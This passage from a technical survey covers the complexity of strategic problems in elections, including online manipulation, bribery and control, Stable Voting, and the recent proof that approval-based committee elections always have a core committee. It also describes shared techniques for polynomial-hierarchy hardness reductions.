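Consecutive outsiders share a block, as do consecutive members, so there are at most 2k blocks. If an algorithm can compute the winners in polynomial time, the problem is therefore in Sigma-2k. With no limit on k, the number of blocks grows with the electorate, and the problem is in PSPACE.

The other levels come from changing who votes first and last:

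| Next to vote | Last to vote | Level with k ≥ 1 coalition members |
|---|---|---|
| member | outsider | Sigma-2k |
| member | member | Sigma-(2k − 1) |
| outsider | outsider | Pi-(2k + 1) |
| outsider | member | Pi-2k |

For each of these bounds, and for PSPACE, Hemaspaandra and colleagues give a voting rule with easily computed winners that makes the problem complete.

They also consider a coalition that does not know the order of the remaining voters and must be able to succeed in every order. The complexity of this problem drops to Sigma-2 because the worst order for the coalition has only two blocks, with all coalition members voting before any outsider. This order is the worst because a vote that works against every later reply also works when the replies come first.

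### A candidate named after a formula

The hardness proof uses a rule under which the ballots evaluate a formula. To find the winners, the returning officer proceeds as follows:

1. Take the candidate whose name comes first alphabetically, and read the name as a Boolean formula whose variables come in numbered blocks.
2. Sort the voters by name. The first voter's ranking sets the variables in block 1, the second voter's ranking those in block 2, and so on.
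3. To decode a ranking, strike out the formula candidate and pair off the others from the bottom up. Each pair sets one variable, to true if the higher-ranked of the two comes first alphabetically and to false otherwise.
4. If the formula is true under this assignment, every candidate wins. If it is false, or if the election does not have the right form, nobody wins.

A formula can be evaluated under a given assignment in polynomial time, so the winner problem is in P. Given a quantified formula with 2k blocks and body φ, the reduction creates a candidate named φ, two candidates for each variable in the largest block, and 2k voters. The odd-numbered voters form the coalition. Each voter can express any assignment to the corresponding block, and every ranking expresses some assignment, so there are no malformed outcomes to rule out. The coalition can guarantee a winner exactly when the quantified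 formula is true.

The election for the running statement "there is an x such that no y makes F true" has three candidates. One is named "(not-x and not-y) or (x and y) or (x and not-y)", which is not-F written out, and the other two can be called Adams and Baker. Voter 1 is the coalition and voter 2 is an outsider. Ranking Adams above Baker means "true".

| Voter 1 prefers | Voter 2 prefers | x | y | not-F | Winners |
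|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | Adams | 1 | 1 | 1 | all three |
| Adams | Baker | 1 | 0 | 1 | all three |
| Baker | Adams | 0 | 1 | 0 | nobody |
| Baker | Baker | 0 | 0 | 1 | all three |

Voter 1 guarantees a winner by ranking Adams above Baker. After the opposite vote, voter 2 can make everyone lose.

Nobody would use this rule in a real election. A candidate could change the result by changing names, and two voters could change it by exchanging ballots. The voters' preferences matter only as a code for truth values. Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe (2012) explain in a companion paper, *The Complexity of Online Voter Control in Sequential Elections*, that they are looking for the greatest complexity such problems can have when winners are easy to compute. An artificial rule is enough for that purpose, because it shows that nobody can improve the upper bounds of Sigma-2k and PSPACE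 for all such rules at once, unless the hierarchy collapses or PSPACE equals a smaller class.

### Plurality, approval and veto

Under plurality, the problem is in P even if voters have different weights. Neither side gains by waiting to see what the other does, so the chain of quantifiers reduces to adding up votes and comparing totals. Suppose the coalition would accept Alice, who has 10 votes, or Ted, who has 8, while Carol has 9 and Bob has 4. Three members and four outsiders have yet to vote. The members should all vote for Alice, and the outsiders can best oppose them by all voting for Carol. Both candidates then finish with 13 votes, so Alice is among the winners. With a fifth outsider, Carol would win alone.

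This depends on counting a tie as a success. If the coalition needs a sole winner, the problem for weighted plurality is coNP-hard even with two candidates, both of them acceptable, because deciding whether the outsiders can force a tie may require deciding whether a list of weights splits into two groups with equal totals, which is NP-complete.

In approval voting, strategies can depend on earlier votes without making the problem hard. Suppose each voter must approve exactly two of the candidates a, b, c and d, and the coalition wants a to win. Outsiders and members take turns. If the first outsider approves b and c, the next member has to approve a and d, which leaves all four tied. If the next outsider approves c and d, the next member has to approve a and b. This can go on for any number of rounds, and no member can choose a ballot in advance. But the best reply is always easy to find.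 The member approves the acceptable candidates, starting with the strongest, and then uses any remaining approvals on the weakest of the others. The outsiders' best strategy is the reverse, so an algorithm can simulate perfect play by both sides and check who wins.

The problem is harder for weighted veto elections, in which each voter vetoes one candidate and the candidate with the least veto weight wins. Suppose the coalition ranks a over b over c over d and would accept a or b. Its members should divide their vetoes between c and d as evenly as possible, and the outsiders should do the same with a and b. If the members have weights 3, 3 and 2 and nobody has voted yet, the best they can do is give c and d at least 3 each. The coalition fails if the outsiders have weights 4 and 4, because they can give a and b 4 each. It succeeds if the outsiders have weights 6 and 2, the same total, because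 they must leave a or b with at most 2. An algorithm can find each side's best split by binary search with an NP oracle and compare the two, which puts the problem in Delta-2.

Hemaspaandra and colleagues obtain the following results, with no limit on the size of the coalition:

| Rule | Votes | Complexity of online manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | weighted or unweighted | in P |
| Plurality, sole winner required | weighted | coNP-hard |
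| Approving, or vetoing, a fixed number of candidates | unweighted | in P |
| Any scoring rule for a fixed number of candidates that distinguishes second place from last | weighted | NP-hard |
| Veto with three candidates | weighted | complete for polynomial time with one NP question |
| Veto with four or more candidates | weighted | Delta-2-complete |

Under a scoring rule, each position in a voter's ranking earns a candidate a fixed number of points. The fourth row gives only a lower bound, which carries over from ordinary weighted manipulation. Where the exact complexity of a rule in the table is known, it is no higher than Delta-2, which lies inside Sigma-2.

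### When the strategic move is not a vote

A strategic voter adds an alternation only if a ballot offers enough choices. In the companion paper on voter control, a dean collects ballots one by one at a faculty meeting and can secretly remove a few of them. For a specially designed voting rule, deciding whether the dean can guarantee a good result is PSPACE-complete even with two candidates. But Hemaspaandra and colleagues prove that the problem is in coNP if the dean can remove at most k ballots, for a fixed k.

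The case k = 1 shows why. To prove that the dean cannot guarantee success, it is enough to list one sequence of hostile votes that defeats a dean who removes nothing and, for each ballot in that sequence, a hostile continuation that defeats a dean who removes that ballot. For larger fixed k, the list branches again after each removal, but its length stays polynomial. A manipulator ranking m candidates can cast m! different ballots, so a list covering them all would usually be too long. If the number of candidates is also fixed, the same argument puts manipulation by k voters in coNP.

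Bribery again allows a large choice of moves. *The Complexity of Online Bribery in Sequential Elections* (Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe, 2019) studies a briber who learns each vote just before the voter casts it and can replace it with any other. With at most k bribes, the problem can be complete for Pi-(2k + 1). A new difficulty in the reduction is that a briber who chooses whom to bribe also chooses which blocks of variables fall under "there exists". The proof therefore rewrites the formula so that the briber gains nothing by choosing blocks other than the intended ones.

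| Strategic move | Designed rule, no limit | Designed rule, at most k moves | Plurality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casting a vote | PSPACE-complete | Sigma-2k-complete | in P |
| Deleting or adding a voter | PSPACE-complete | coNP-complete | in P |
| Bribing a voter | PSPACE-complete | Pi-(2k + 1)-complete | in P, but NP-complete with both prices and weights |

Acting without knowledge of the future can even make a problem easier. In *The Complexity of Controlling Candidate-Sequential Elections*, Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe (2012) imagine a department that interviews job candidates one at a time, with a chair who can scare off a limited number of them. For one specially constructed voting rule, the chair's problem is PSPACE-complete even with a single voter. Under plurality it is in P, although the ordinary version, in which the chair knows all the votes in advance, is NP-complete. The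 sequential version is easier because the chair has to plan for the worst case. If more unwelcome candidates remain than the chair can scare off, one of them might top every ballot, so the chair cannot guarantee an acceptable winner.

### "Some rule is this hard" and "this rule is this hard"

The PSPACE theorem for online manipulation shows that the problem is PSPACE-complete for at least one rule whose winners can be computed in polynomial time. Someone proving such a theorem can choose the rule and build the formula into it. The theorems about Kemeny, Young and Dodgson elections concern existing rules, so their proofs had to encode the formula in the candidates and votes. The PSPACE theorem does not establish the complexity of online manipulation for any particular rule that people use. For plurality, the problem is in P.

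Three papers from 2026 prove PSPACE-completeness for rules that nobody designed to be hard. *The Complexity of Strategic Behavior in Primary Elections* (Cleveland, de Keijzer and Polukarov, 2026) studies the problem closest to the coalition's question. Parties hold primaries one after another, a general election follows, and the candidate with the most votes wins each contest. Deciding whether a strategic voter can guarantee a good enough result, whatever the other strategic voters do, is PSPACE-complete if the number of primaries is unlimited. In the proof, each variable is a party with two politicians, one for "true" and one for "false". The strategic voter decides the primaries for the variables under "there exists", and an opponent decides the rest. The preferences of ordinary voters encode the formula. In the general election, each clause has a voter who supports a nominee that makes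 the clause true, if there is one, and otherwise supports the candidate whom the strategic voter wants to defeat.

Plurality voting in sequence can also be hard if the question changes. *Equilibria of Plurality Voting with Abstentions* (Desmedt and Elkind, 2010) studies voters who act separately, know one another's preferences, and abstain if voting would change nothing. It gives an algorithm that finds an equilibrium in polynomial time when the number of candidates is fixed. Desmedt and Elkind conjectured that deciding whether a given candidate wins in equilibrium is PSPACE-complete in general. *Subgame-Perfect Nash Equilibria of Plurality Voting with Abstention* (Elkind, 2026) proves this for a version in which each voter may vote only for candidates near the top of their own ranking. Elkind credits the construction to the AI model Astra.

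For the formula "for every x there is a y that makes F true", the construction gives ten voters and ten candidates. The x-voter and the y-voter go first, and each either votes for their own candidate, which means "true", or abstains, which means "false". Next come voters for the three clauses, and then five more whose preferences ensure that either a candidate f wins alone or f ties with many others at one vote each. The x-voter wants f to win alone and the y-voter wants the tie. A clause voter prefers the tie if the clause is true and a win for f alone if it is false, and can make f win alone by voting for f. If the x-voter abstains, the y-voter votes, every clause is true, and nine candidates tie. So the x-voter votes, which sets x = 1. One clause is then false whatever the y-voter does, and f wins alone. The conjecture remains open for voters who may vote for anyone, though Elkind strongly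 believes that this case is PSPACE-hard too.

Alternation can also arise without strategic voters. Dickey, Psomas and Terzoglou (2026) prove in *Stable Voting is PSPACE-Complete* that just finding the winner is PSPACE-complete under Stable Voting, a rule that stablevoting.org uses for public polls. The simpler of its two versions goes through all ordered pairs of candidates (A, B), starting with the largest majority for A over B, and elects A from the first pair in which A would win if B were removed. Checking whether A would win requires applying the same rule to the smaller election. In one example with 15 candidates, the winner beats only one opponent, even though another candidate beats ten. In the reduction, removing one of two candidates sets a variable, and the order of the majorities determines whether that variable is existentially or universally quantified.

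Online manipulation of Stable Voting is therefore PSPACE-hard even when a single manipulator casts the last vote. The winner depends only on the order of the majorities by size, and one can enlarge the gaps between them until no single ballot affects that order. The manipulator then has no influence, but determining whether the favourite wins is as hard as it is without a manipulator.

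## Committees in the core: hard to check, always there, and easy to find

In an approval-based committee election, n voters elect a committee of k members by each approving any number of candidates. Each voter judges a committee by how many of its members they approve. A common aim is proportional representation, which means roughly that a tenth of the voters, if they agree, should decide a tenth of the seats.

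About ten years ago, Haris Aziz and colleagues proposed a version of the core, already familiar from partitions, to make this aim exact. The quota q = n/k is the number of voters per seat. A group of voters S blocks a committee W if there is a set of candidates T such that |S| ≥ q·|T| and every member of S approves more candidates in T than in W. The core is the set of committees that no group blocks.

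*Computation of Approximately Stable Committees in Approval-based Elections* (Gao, Sun and Vondrák, 2025) gives an example with five voters and three seats. Voters 1, 2 and 3 approve a, b and c, while voters 4 and 5 approve d and e. The committee {a, b, c} consists of the most popular candidates. But the quota is 5/3 voters per seat, so voters 4 and 5 are enough to claim one seat, and both prefer {d} to {a, b, c}, which contains nobody they approve.

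The committee {a, b, d} is in the core. Any of the first three voters would need all of a, b and c to gain, which takes the support of all five voters, and voters 4 and 5 would not agree. Voters 4 and 5 would need both d and e to gain, but they are entitled to only one seat. The committee {a, d, e} is also in the core, although it gives the minority two of the three seats, because the majority's share of 1.8 seats entitles it to only one.

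### Two quantifiers and a hard check

For a given T, the strongest possible group consists of everyone who prefers T to W. A core committee therefore exists if

∃W ∀T ≠ ∅: fewer than q·|T| voters prefer T to W.

Deciding whether a committee in the core exists is in Sigma-2, and verifying that a given committee is in the core is in coNP. Brill, Gölz and colleagues (2022) proved in *Approval-based apportionment* that verification is coNP-complete. Verification is also coNP-complete in additive hedonic games, where existence is Sigma-2-complete, so it was natural to guess that existence is Sigma-2-complete for committees too.

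A hardness proof would have had to turn every false formula into an election with an empty core. The reductions for partitions build on small games without a stable outcome, such as the five musicians, but nobody could find a committee election with an empty core. *On the Edge of Core (Non-)Emptiness* (Berker, Tewolde et al., 2025) notes that every voting rule known at the time sometimes elected a committee outside the core, but this did not prove that any election has an empty core.

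Partial results suggested that a core committee always exists. In the conference version of their paper, Brill, Gölz and colleagues (2019) proved this for elections where the candidates are parties that can each hold any number of seats. *The Core of Approval-Based Committee Elections with Few Seats* (Peters, 2025) proved existence for up to eight seats, *Core Existence in Approval-Based Committee Elections with up to Seven Voter Types* (Becker, Greger and Peters, 2026) for at most seven different ballots, and *Nash Core in Multiwinner Election* (Goel, Jiang and Zhou, 2026) for at most eight voters. For elections of any size, Gao and colleagues proved that some committee is stable if a group needs 3.65 times the usual number of voters to block it.

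*Existence of the Core in Approval-Based Committee Elections* (Becker, Greger and Peters, September 2026) settled the question by showing that every approval-based committee election has a core committee and that an algorithm can find one in polynomial time.

### A stricter condition with a certificate

Becker and colleagues prove that a stricter condition, core+, is always attainable. It also rules out fractional deviations, in which part of a voter can join a group and the group can propose parts of candidates. Let yᵢ ≥ 0 be the part of voter i that joins, with at least one yᵢ above zero, and let z_c ≥ 0 be the proposed amount of candidate c. Write uᵢ(W) for the number of members of W that voter i approves. The deviation blocks W if the total of the yᵢ is at least q times the total of the z_c and, for every voter i,

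(sum of z_c over approved c outside W) + (sum of min(yᵢ, z_c) over approved c in W) ≥ (uᵢ(W) + 1)·yᵢ.

If all the yᵢ and z_c are 0 or 1, this is the ordinary definition of blocking. A committee that satisfies core+ is therefore in the core.

Allowing fractions makes the check easier. A search for whole voters and candidates has to consider combinations, but a search for fractions is a linear program, a problem with continuous variables and linear conditions that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. (To remove the minimum, one replaces min(yᵢ, z_c) with a new variable that may exceed neither number.) By the duality theorem for linear programs, if no fractional deviation exists, a second system of linear conditions has a solution. Becker and colleagues interpret that solution as a set of payments. Each voter has one unit of money, pays some of it to approved committee members and keeps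 the rest in reserve. A committee satisfies core+ exactly when some payments meet four conditions:

| Condition | Requirement |
|---|---|
| P1 | Each voter's payments and reserve add up to 1. |
| P2 | No voter pays any committee member more than the voter keeps in reserve. |
| P3 | The supporters of each candidate outside the committee hold less than q in reserve between them. |
| P4 | No committee member receives more than q. |

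Such payments rule out blocking. Suppose that a group S can afford a set T that all its members prefer to W. Let each voter in S pay for the approved candidates in T, giving those already in W what the voter pays them now and each newcomer an amount equal to the voter's whole reserve. The voter approves more candidates in T than in W, so the approved newcomers outnumber the approved members of W that T leaves out. By P2, the voter pays each newcomer at least as much as the member it replaces, and the payment to an extra newcomer equals the reserve. Each voter in S therefore pays at least 1, and the group pays at least |S|. But by P3 and P4, no candidate in T receives more than q, and the newcomers receive less. The total is below q·|T|, so |S| < q·|T|, which contradicts the assumption that S can afford T.

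In the election with five voters, the committee {a, b, d} has such a certificate. Voters 1, 2 and 3 each pay 1/3 to a and 1/3 to b and keep 1/3. Voters 4 and 5 each pay 1/2 to d and keep 1/2. Each committee member receives 1, the supporters of c keep 1 in total, and so do the supporters of e. These amounts are all below the quota of 5/3. For {a, b, c}, voters 4 and 5 have nobody to pay, so they keep 2 between them, which violates P3 for d, the candidate with whom they can block.

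### A good rule that overcharges two voters

To find a committee with a certificate, Becker and colleagues start from proportional approval voting, which Thorvald Thiele proposed in 1895. A voter who approves u members of a committee contributes 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/u to its score, and the committee with the highest score wins. Suppose each voter divides their unit of money equally among the reserve and the u approved members, so that each share is 1/(u + 1). These payments satisfy P1 and P2, and for a winning committee they also satisfy P3.

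The proof of P3 adds a candidate to a winning committee and then removes a member. Adding the candidate raises the score by exactly the reserves of that candidate's supporters. The committee then has k + 1 members, and the losses from removing each of them alone add up to at most n, so removing some member lowers the score by at most n/(k + 1). If the supporters' reserves totaled n/k or more, the swap would raise the score, which is impossible for a winning committee.

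But equal payments can violate P4. Take four voters and eight seats, so the quota is 1/2. Voters 1 and 2 approve c₁ and c₂. Voter 1 also approves c₃, and voter 2 also approves c₄. Voters 3 and 4 approve c₅ to c₁₀. The committee W = {c₁, c₂, c₅, …, c₁₀} ties for the highest score. Voters 1 and 2 can afford four seats, and the set {c₁, c₂, c₃, c₄} gives each of them three approved candidates instead of two. Under equal payments, they each pay 1/3 to c₁ and 1/3 to c₂, so both candidates receive 2/3, more than the quota.

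W still fails if the payments are lower. If c₁ and c₂ each receive at most 1/2, voters 1 and 2 have at least 1 left between them, so one of them has at least 1/2 left. This violates P3 for that voter's other favourite.

### Harmonic entropy

Becker and colleagues therefore replace the score with one that accounts for the limit on payments. Harmonic entropy, F, measures how evenly a voter has divided the money among the reserve and the payments. For an equal division into d parts, F is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(d − 1), the same as the voter's contribution under Thiele's rule. For an unequal division, one takes money from the largest parts to create a new part, until they are level with it. By definition, this raises F by the size of the largest part before the step. Repeating the step eventually makes all the parts equal, which determines F for the original division.

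For W, voters 1 and 2 do best within P4 by paying 1/4 each to c₁ and c₂ and keeping 1/2. Levelling takes 1/4 from the reserve and leaves four equal parts, with F = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 = 11/6. The original division therefore has F = 11/6 − 1/2 = 4/3, compared with 3/2 for three equal parts.

The value of a committee is the largest total of F over all voters that any payments satisfying P1, P2 and P4 can achieve. It distinguishes W from another committee, W′, with the same score under Thiele's rule:

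| | W | W′ |
|---|---|---|
| Members | c₁, c₂, c₅ to c₁₀ | c₁, c₂, c₃, c₅ to c₉ |
| Approved members for voters 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 2, 2, 6, 6 | 3, 2, 5, 5 |
| Score under Thiele's rule | 7.90 | 7.90 |
| Value under harmonic entropy | 7.57 | 7.79 |
| In the core? | no | yes |

The best payments for W′ are also a certificate. Voter 1 pays 1/6 each to c₁ and c₂, pays 1/3 to c₃ and keeps 1/3. Voter 2 divides the money into thirds, and voters 3 and 4 divide theirs into sixths. Then c₁ and c₂ receive 1/2 each, and the supporters of c₄ and of c₁₀ have 1/3 unspent.

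### Swapping one member at a time

The algorithm starts with any committee of k members. As long as replacing one member with an outsider raises the value by enough, it makes the replacement. Linear programs compute the values closely enough for this purpose. When the algorithm stops, the committee satisfies core+, because a committee without a certificate always allows a worthwhile swap:

1. The best payments for such a committee satisfy every condition except P3. Some outsider c therefore has supporters with at least q in reserve.
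2. If c joins, each supporter can create a payment to c by levelling, which raises F by the voter's reserve. The value rises by at least q. If c would receive more than q, a mixture of the old and new payments respects the limit and still gains q.
3. The committee now has k + 1 members. Suppose the voters pass their reserves to approved members who have received less than q. The voters have n units in total, so some member d receives at most n/(k + 1). For suitably chosen payments, each supporter of d has no reserve left and pays nobody more than d. When d leaves, that payment becomes the voter's new reserve, and F falls by its size. The value therefore falls by at most n/(k + 1).

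The swap gains at least n/k − n/(k + 1) = n/(k(k + 1)). The algorithm requires each swap to gain at least half this much, to allow for errors in approximating the values. Since no committee's value exceeds n(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k), the algorithm makes at most 2k(k + 1)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k) swaps. For eight seats, the limit is 391 swaps, regardless of the number of voters.

The ABCVotingLean project has verified the existence theorem for the quota n/k in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer checks step by step. Becker and colleagues report that GPT-6 Astra found the voting rule and the proof in a long interactive session. They first asked it for a better approximation to the core, and later suggested aiming for core+.

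The theorem also holds for the smaller Droop quota, n/(k + 1), if a group needs strictly more than |T| · n/(k + 1) voters to block. A polynomial-time algorithm can also find a core committee for this quota. A committee that satisfies the Droop version of core+ always exists, but it is not known whether an algorithm can find one in polynomial time.

### Why a hard check did not make the search hard

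The existence problem is now trivial, because the answer is always "yes". No reduction from quantified formulas to it can exist, since a false formula would have no election to map to. The Sigma-2 form of the question was correct, but it only ever gave an upper bound. Verification remains as hard as before:

| Task | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Decide whether a core committee exists | always yes |
| Find a core committee | polynomial time |
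| Decide whether a given committee is in the core | coNP-complete |
| Decide whether a given committee satisfies core+ | polynomial time |
| Decide whether some committee has a harmonic entropy value of at least B | NP-complete |
| Find a core committee that is also Pareto optimal | not in polynomial time unless P = NP |

The algorithm avoids the hard check because it looks only for committees with a certificate. A committee from another source may be in the core without a certificate, and the linear program cannot confirm that it is. Such committees must exist unless P = NP, because if core and core+ always coincided, the linear program would solve a coNP-complete problem.

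Guaranteed existence alone does not make the search easy. Boolean hedonic games always have a core-stable partition, yet finding one is NP-hard. It helps if some stricter property is always attainable and easy to check. If finding a committee with such a property were NP-hard, the committees found along the way would serve as short proofs that a formula is unsatisfiable, and NP would equal coNP. This does not guarantee a fast algorithm, but core+ has one because the number of swaps is limited.

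As the last row of the table shows, the search becomes hard again if the committee must also be Pareto optimal. A committee is Pareto optimal if no other committee of the same size gives some voter more approved members and no voter fewer. The committees with the highest harmonic entropy value are both Pareto optimal and in the core, so a committee with both properties always exists. But Becker and colleagues cite a theorem of Chris Dong that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee Pareto optimality together with even a much weaker form of proportional representation. Local search stops too early to guarantee both.

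The guarantee that a core committee exists depends on the rule that every member of a blocking group must gain. The strict core drops this rule and can be empty. Becker and colleagues give an example with two seats and four voters, each of whom approves a single, different candidate. Any committee leaves at least two voters without an approved member. Those two are enough to claim one seat, and giving it to a candidate one of them approves helps that voter and doesn't hurt the other, so no committee is in the strict core.

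### Projects with different costs

In participatory budgeting, residents vote on which projects a city will fund from a fixed budget, and each group may spend its share of that budget. Committees are the special case in which all projects cost the same. In *Core Up-To-One for Participatory Budgeting with Additive Utilities*, Skowron (2026) extends harmonic entropy to unequal costs and to voters who value projects differently, on a scale from 0 to 1. He proves that there is always an affordable selection for which no group can use its share to give every member at least one more unit of value. If voters only count the selected projects they approve, any gain is at least one project, so the selection is in the core.

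The guarantee fails if voters care about how much money goes to projects they approve, as Maly (2023) showed in *The core of an approval-based PB instance can be empty*. Langevin, Narayan and colleagues (2026), in *A Tight Bound on the Approximate Core for Participatory Budgeting*, present a version of the example with three voters, A, B and C, and a budget of 9. Each voter has two projects that nobody else approves, costing 1 and 3, and each pair of voters has a joint project costing 5. Each voter's share is 3. The budget covers at most one joint project:

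- If it pays for none, each voter must get the project costing 3, since otherwise that voter would block alone. Any two voters can then block with their joint project, which raises both from 3 to 5.
- If it pays for the joint project of A and B, voter C must get the project costing 3. At most 1 remains, so A or B, say A, gets only 5. Together, A and C can spend 6 on their joint project and A's project costing 1. This gives A 6 instead of 5, and C 5 instead of at most 4.

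The other two joint projects lead to the same result, so the core is empty. If the three voters counted projects instead of money, the three projects costing 1 and any two of those costing 3 would form a selection in the core.

Elections with an empty core remove the obstacle that ruled out a Sigma-2-hardness proof for committees, but they do not prove hardness. Langevin and colleagues study how much the shares of blocking groups must shrink for a stable selection to exist. For three voters who care about money, dividing every share by 7/6 is always enough, and no smaller factor always works.

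## What the reductions have in common and where they differ

Every committee election has a committee in the core, so no such election can represent a false formula. In the other cases the answer can be "no", and the hardness proofs have much in common.

| Case | Source problem | What encodes the outer assignment | What encodes the inner assignment | What rules out malformed choices | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
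| Strict core, agents with goals | ∃X ∀Y not-F | which of x and not-x has its goal | literal agents in the blocking group | agents who refuse to share a group | Sigma-2-complete |
| Core, fractional games | complement of min-max clique | which of two sets of agents stays available | a clique among the available agents | copies of a game with an empty core | Sigma-2-complete |
| Majority-optimal package | ∃X ∀Y not-F | T and F issues of the outer variables | a voter's improving flips towards one fixed challenger | alarm issues and two switches | Sigma-2-complete |
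| Popular partition, additive games | ∃X ∀Y D, with D in DNF | which literal agent pairs with t | literal agents who join a pianist | large negative values and a majority cycle | Sigma-2-complete |
| Safe agenda | ∀X ∃Y F | the majority's answers on the outer variables | an assignment that makes the majority view consistent | two guard variables and copies of the agenda | Pi-2-complete |
| Deleting candidates, Kemeny | ∃X ∀Y not-F, by way of vertex covers | the candidates the chair deletes | a smallest vertex cover | a limit on deletions and a count of vertices | Sigma-2-complete |
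| Voting in sequence, designed rule | formula with 2k blocks | the coalition's ballots | the outsiders' ballots | nothing, since every ballot encodes an assignment | Sigma-2k-complete |
| Committee in the core | none possible | | | | always "yes" |

Strongly popular partitions are not in the table because, as Gilboa explains, their uniqueness calls for a different approach.

### The common recipe

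1. Choose the form of the formula. Most proofs use "there is an X such that no Y satisfies all the clauses", because an agent or a voter can easily imitate a clause.
2. Make outcomes carry outer assignments. Each outer variable needs two options that are equally safe in themselves, so that only the formula can decide between them.
3. Make challengers carry inner assignments.
4. Make a challenge succeed exactly when the two assignments together satisfy F.
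5. Rule out everything else. Outcomes that encode nothing must lose to some challenger, and challengers that cheat must fail against the good outcomes.

The constructions differ most in step 4. In the strict core, each clause agent has a veto, so a single false clause stops the blocking group. A vote between partitions has no vetoes, so Bullinger and Gilboa set m term agents against m − 1 fillers, and the rival loses unless all the term agents support it. In Kemeny elections, a satisfying Y lowers the minimum vertex cover size by one, which is enough to keep the chair's favourite from winning.

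Step 3 has an exception in the majority elections of Lukasiewicz and Malizia, where the main challenger is the same package whatever the inner assignment is. The inner assignment appears only in the sequence of flips by which a voter reaches that package. This works because comparing two packages is NP-complete. In the hedonic games, comparing two outcomes is quick, so the challenger itself has to encode the inner assignment. In the agenda problem of Endriss and colleagues, a satisfying Y makes the majority's view consistent instead of defeating it.

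### The step that usually fails

Judging by these cases, step 5 is the usual obstacle. Steps 3 and 4 are enough to prove that verification is hard, because the outcome to be checked is given in the input. An existence proof must also deal with every unintended outcome, which may explain why researchers often settle verification first. Bullinger and Gilboa list three further settings in which verifying a popular partition is coNP-complete but the exact complexity of existence is open: groups of at most three, agents who see one another as friends, enemies or neutrals, and altruistic agents.

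A proof usually makes unintended outcomes unstable by including a small instance that has no stable outcome. Such an instance may be hard to find. For fractional games with symmetric values of 0 and 1, Aziz and colleagues report that the existence of one was an open question for some time. They found one with 40 agents and do not know whether a smaller one exists. For committees, Becker and colleagues proved that no instance lacks a stable outcome.

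The unstable instance must also become stable when the outcome is well-formed. The 40-agent game, for example, becomes stable when one particular agent has a better place to go. Bullinger and Gilboa include one unstable instance in their additive game and one per term in their fractional game.

Kemeny elections always have a winner, so there is no unstable instance to include. Fitzsimmons and colleagues instead count vertices to show that a chair gains nothing by deleting both or neither of the candidates for a variable.

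Some attempts fail before step 1 because the challenges do not depend on the outcome. Woeginger discusses dividing a friendship graph into cliques so that everyone is in a largest clique that contains them. The size of each person's largest clique is fixed by the graph. An algorithm can therefore find the sum of these sizes by binary search with an NP oracle, then check whether some partition into cliques reaches that sum. This puts the problem in Theta-2, so it is unlikely to be Sigma-2-complete.

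### Choosing the source problem

A reduction directly from quantified formulas must carry out all five steps. Grüne and Wulf (2023), in *Completeness in the Polynomial Hierarchy for many natural Problems*, quote Woeginger's complaint that such proofs are usually tedious and mostly start from quantified satisfiability itself.

Restricting the formulas first can simplify the construction. Some restrictions require no rewriting. For example, a reduction can assume that no term of a DNF contains only outer literals, because the proposer could make such a term true and win at once. Other restrictions require rewriting the formula, as when Peters uses a circle of implications to limit how often each variable occurs. This is useful when the target must be sparse, as in additive games where each agent cares about only a few others. For agents with goals, limiting each clause to three literals is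 enough, because no goal then mentions more than five other agents.

An intermediate problem takes more work at first, but later proofs can reuse it. Fitzsimmons and colleagues point out that NP-hardness proofs for election scores start from simple problems such as vertex cover, but no suitable Sigma-2 version of vertex cover existed, so they had to prove their own versions complete before reducing them to control.

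Researchers had already used the same strategy for Theta-2. According to *A Richer Understanding of the Complexity of Election Systems*, the proof for Kemeny winners starts from a "member" problem about smallest feedback arc sets, and the proof for Young winners starts from a "compare" problem about which of two collections of sets has more sets that do not overlap.

An intermediate problem can also be an easier version of the target. Aziz and colleagues first allow some agents to receive a subsidy when they are alone and prove that core existence is Sigma-2-complete for these games. They then replace each subsidy with new friends. An agent who would receive 3/4 alone gets three new friends who are friends with one another, because a clique of four gives each member 3/4.

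### Min-max clique

Aziz and colleagues' proof starts with min-max clique, a problem that Ker-I Ko and Chih-Long Lin studied in 1995. The input is a number k and a graph whose vertices lie in the cells of a grid. The task is to decide whether, for every way of choosing one cell from each row, the vertices in the chosen cells include a clique of size k. This is Pi-2-complete, even with two columns. The complement, deciding whether some choice of cells leaves no clique of size k, is Sigma-2-complete.

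With two columns, choosing a cell is like setting an outer variable. The running formula F(x, y) = (x or y) and (not-x or not-y) and (not-x or y) gives this grid, with one vertex for each literal in each clause:

| Row | First cell | Second cell |
|---|---|---|
| x | x from clause 1 | not-x from clause 2, not-x from clause 3 |
| y | y from clause 1, not-y from clause 2, y from clause 3 | copies of the same three |

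An edge joins two vertices if they come from different clauses and do not contradict each other, so a clique of size three contains a true literal from every clause. The second row has the same literals either way, so only the first row matters. If the proposer chooses the second cell for x, then y from clause 1 and the two copies of not-x form a clique of size three. If the proposer chooses the first cell, which stands for x = 1, there is no clique of size three, because clause 2 can contribute only not-y and clause 3 only y, which contradict each other.

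Peters remarks that min-max clique seems well suited to hedonic games. A blocking group is a set of agents who all want to be together, and a clique of friends is the simplest example. A reduction from formulas has to build agents for clauses and make them act together, but in a reduction from min-max clique, the clique is already a group of agents that can block.

In the fractional reduction, each row has an extra agent that must join the agents of one cell to escape its copy of the 40-agent game. The agents in that cell are then too well off to leave. Those in the other cell remain available, and each gets (k − 2)/(k − 1) from being in a clique of size k − 1. A clique of k available agents would block the partition, because each member would get the higher value (k − 1)/k.

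A large group with a few missing friendships might also give its members a high average. To prevent this, the reduction first adds vertices joined to all others and raises k until a clique of size k fills more than half of the available cells. An agent in a group of r that includes a non-friend gets at most (r − 2)/r, which is below (k − 2)/(k − 1) because r is now less than 2(k − 1).

Ordinary cliques serve the same purpose in verification proofs. *Solving Four Open Problems about Core Stability in Altruistic Hedonic Games* relies on the fact that a graph is a clique of size k if every vertex has at least k − 1 neighbours and the graph has no more vertices and edges in total than such a clique. The first condition corresponds to agents who want enough friends in their group, and the second to agents who will not accept too many enemies. An existence proof would also need a way for partitions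 to select among cells, which a single graph does not provide.

### Lifting a proof from NP

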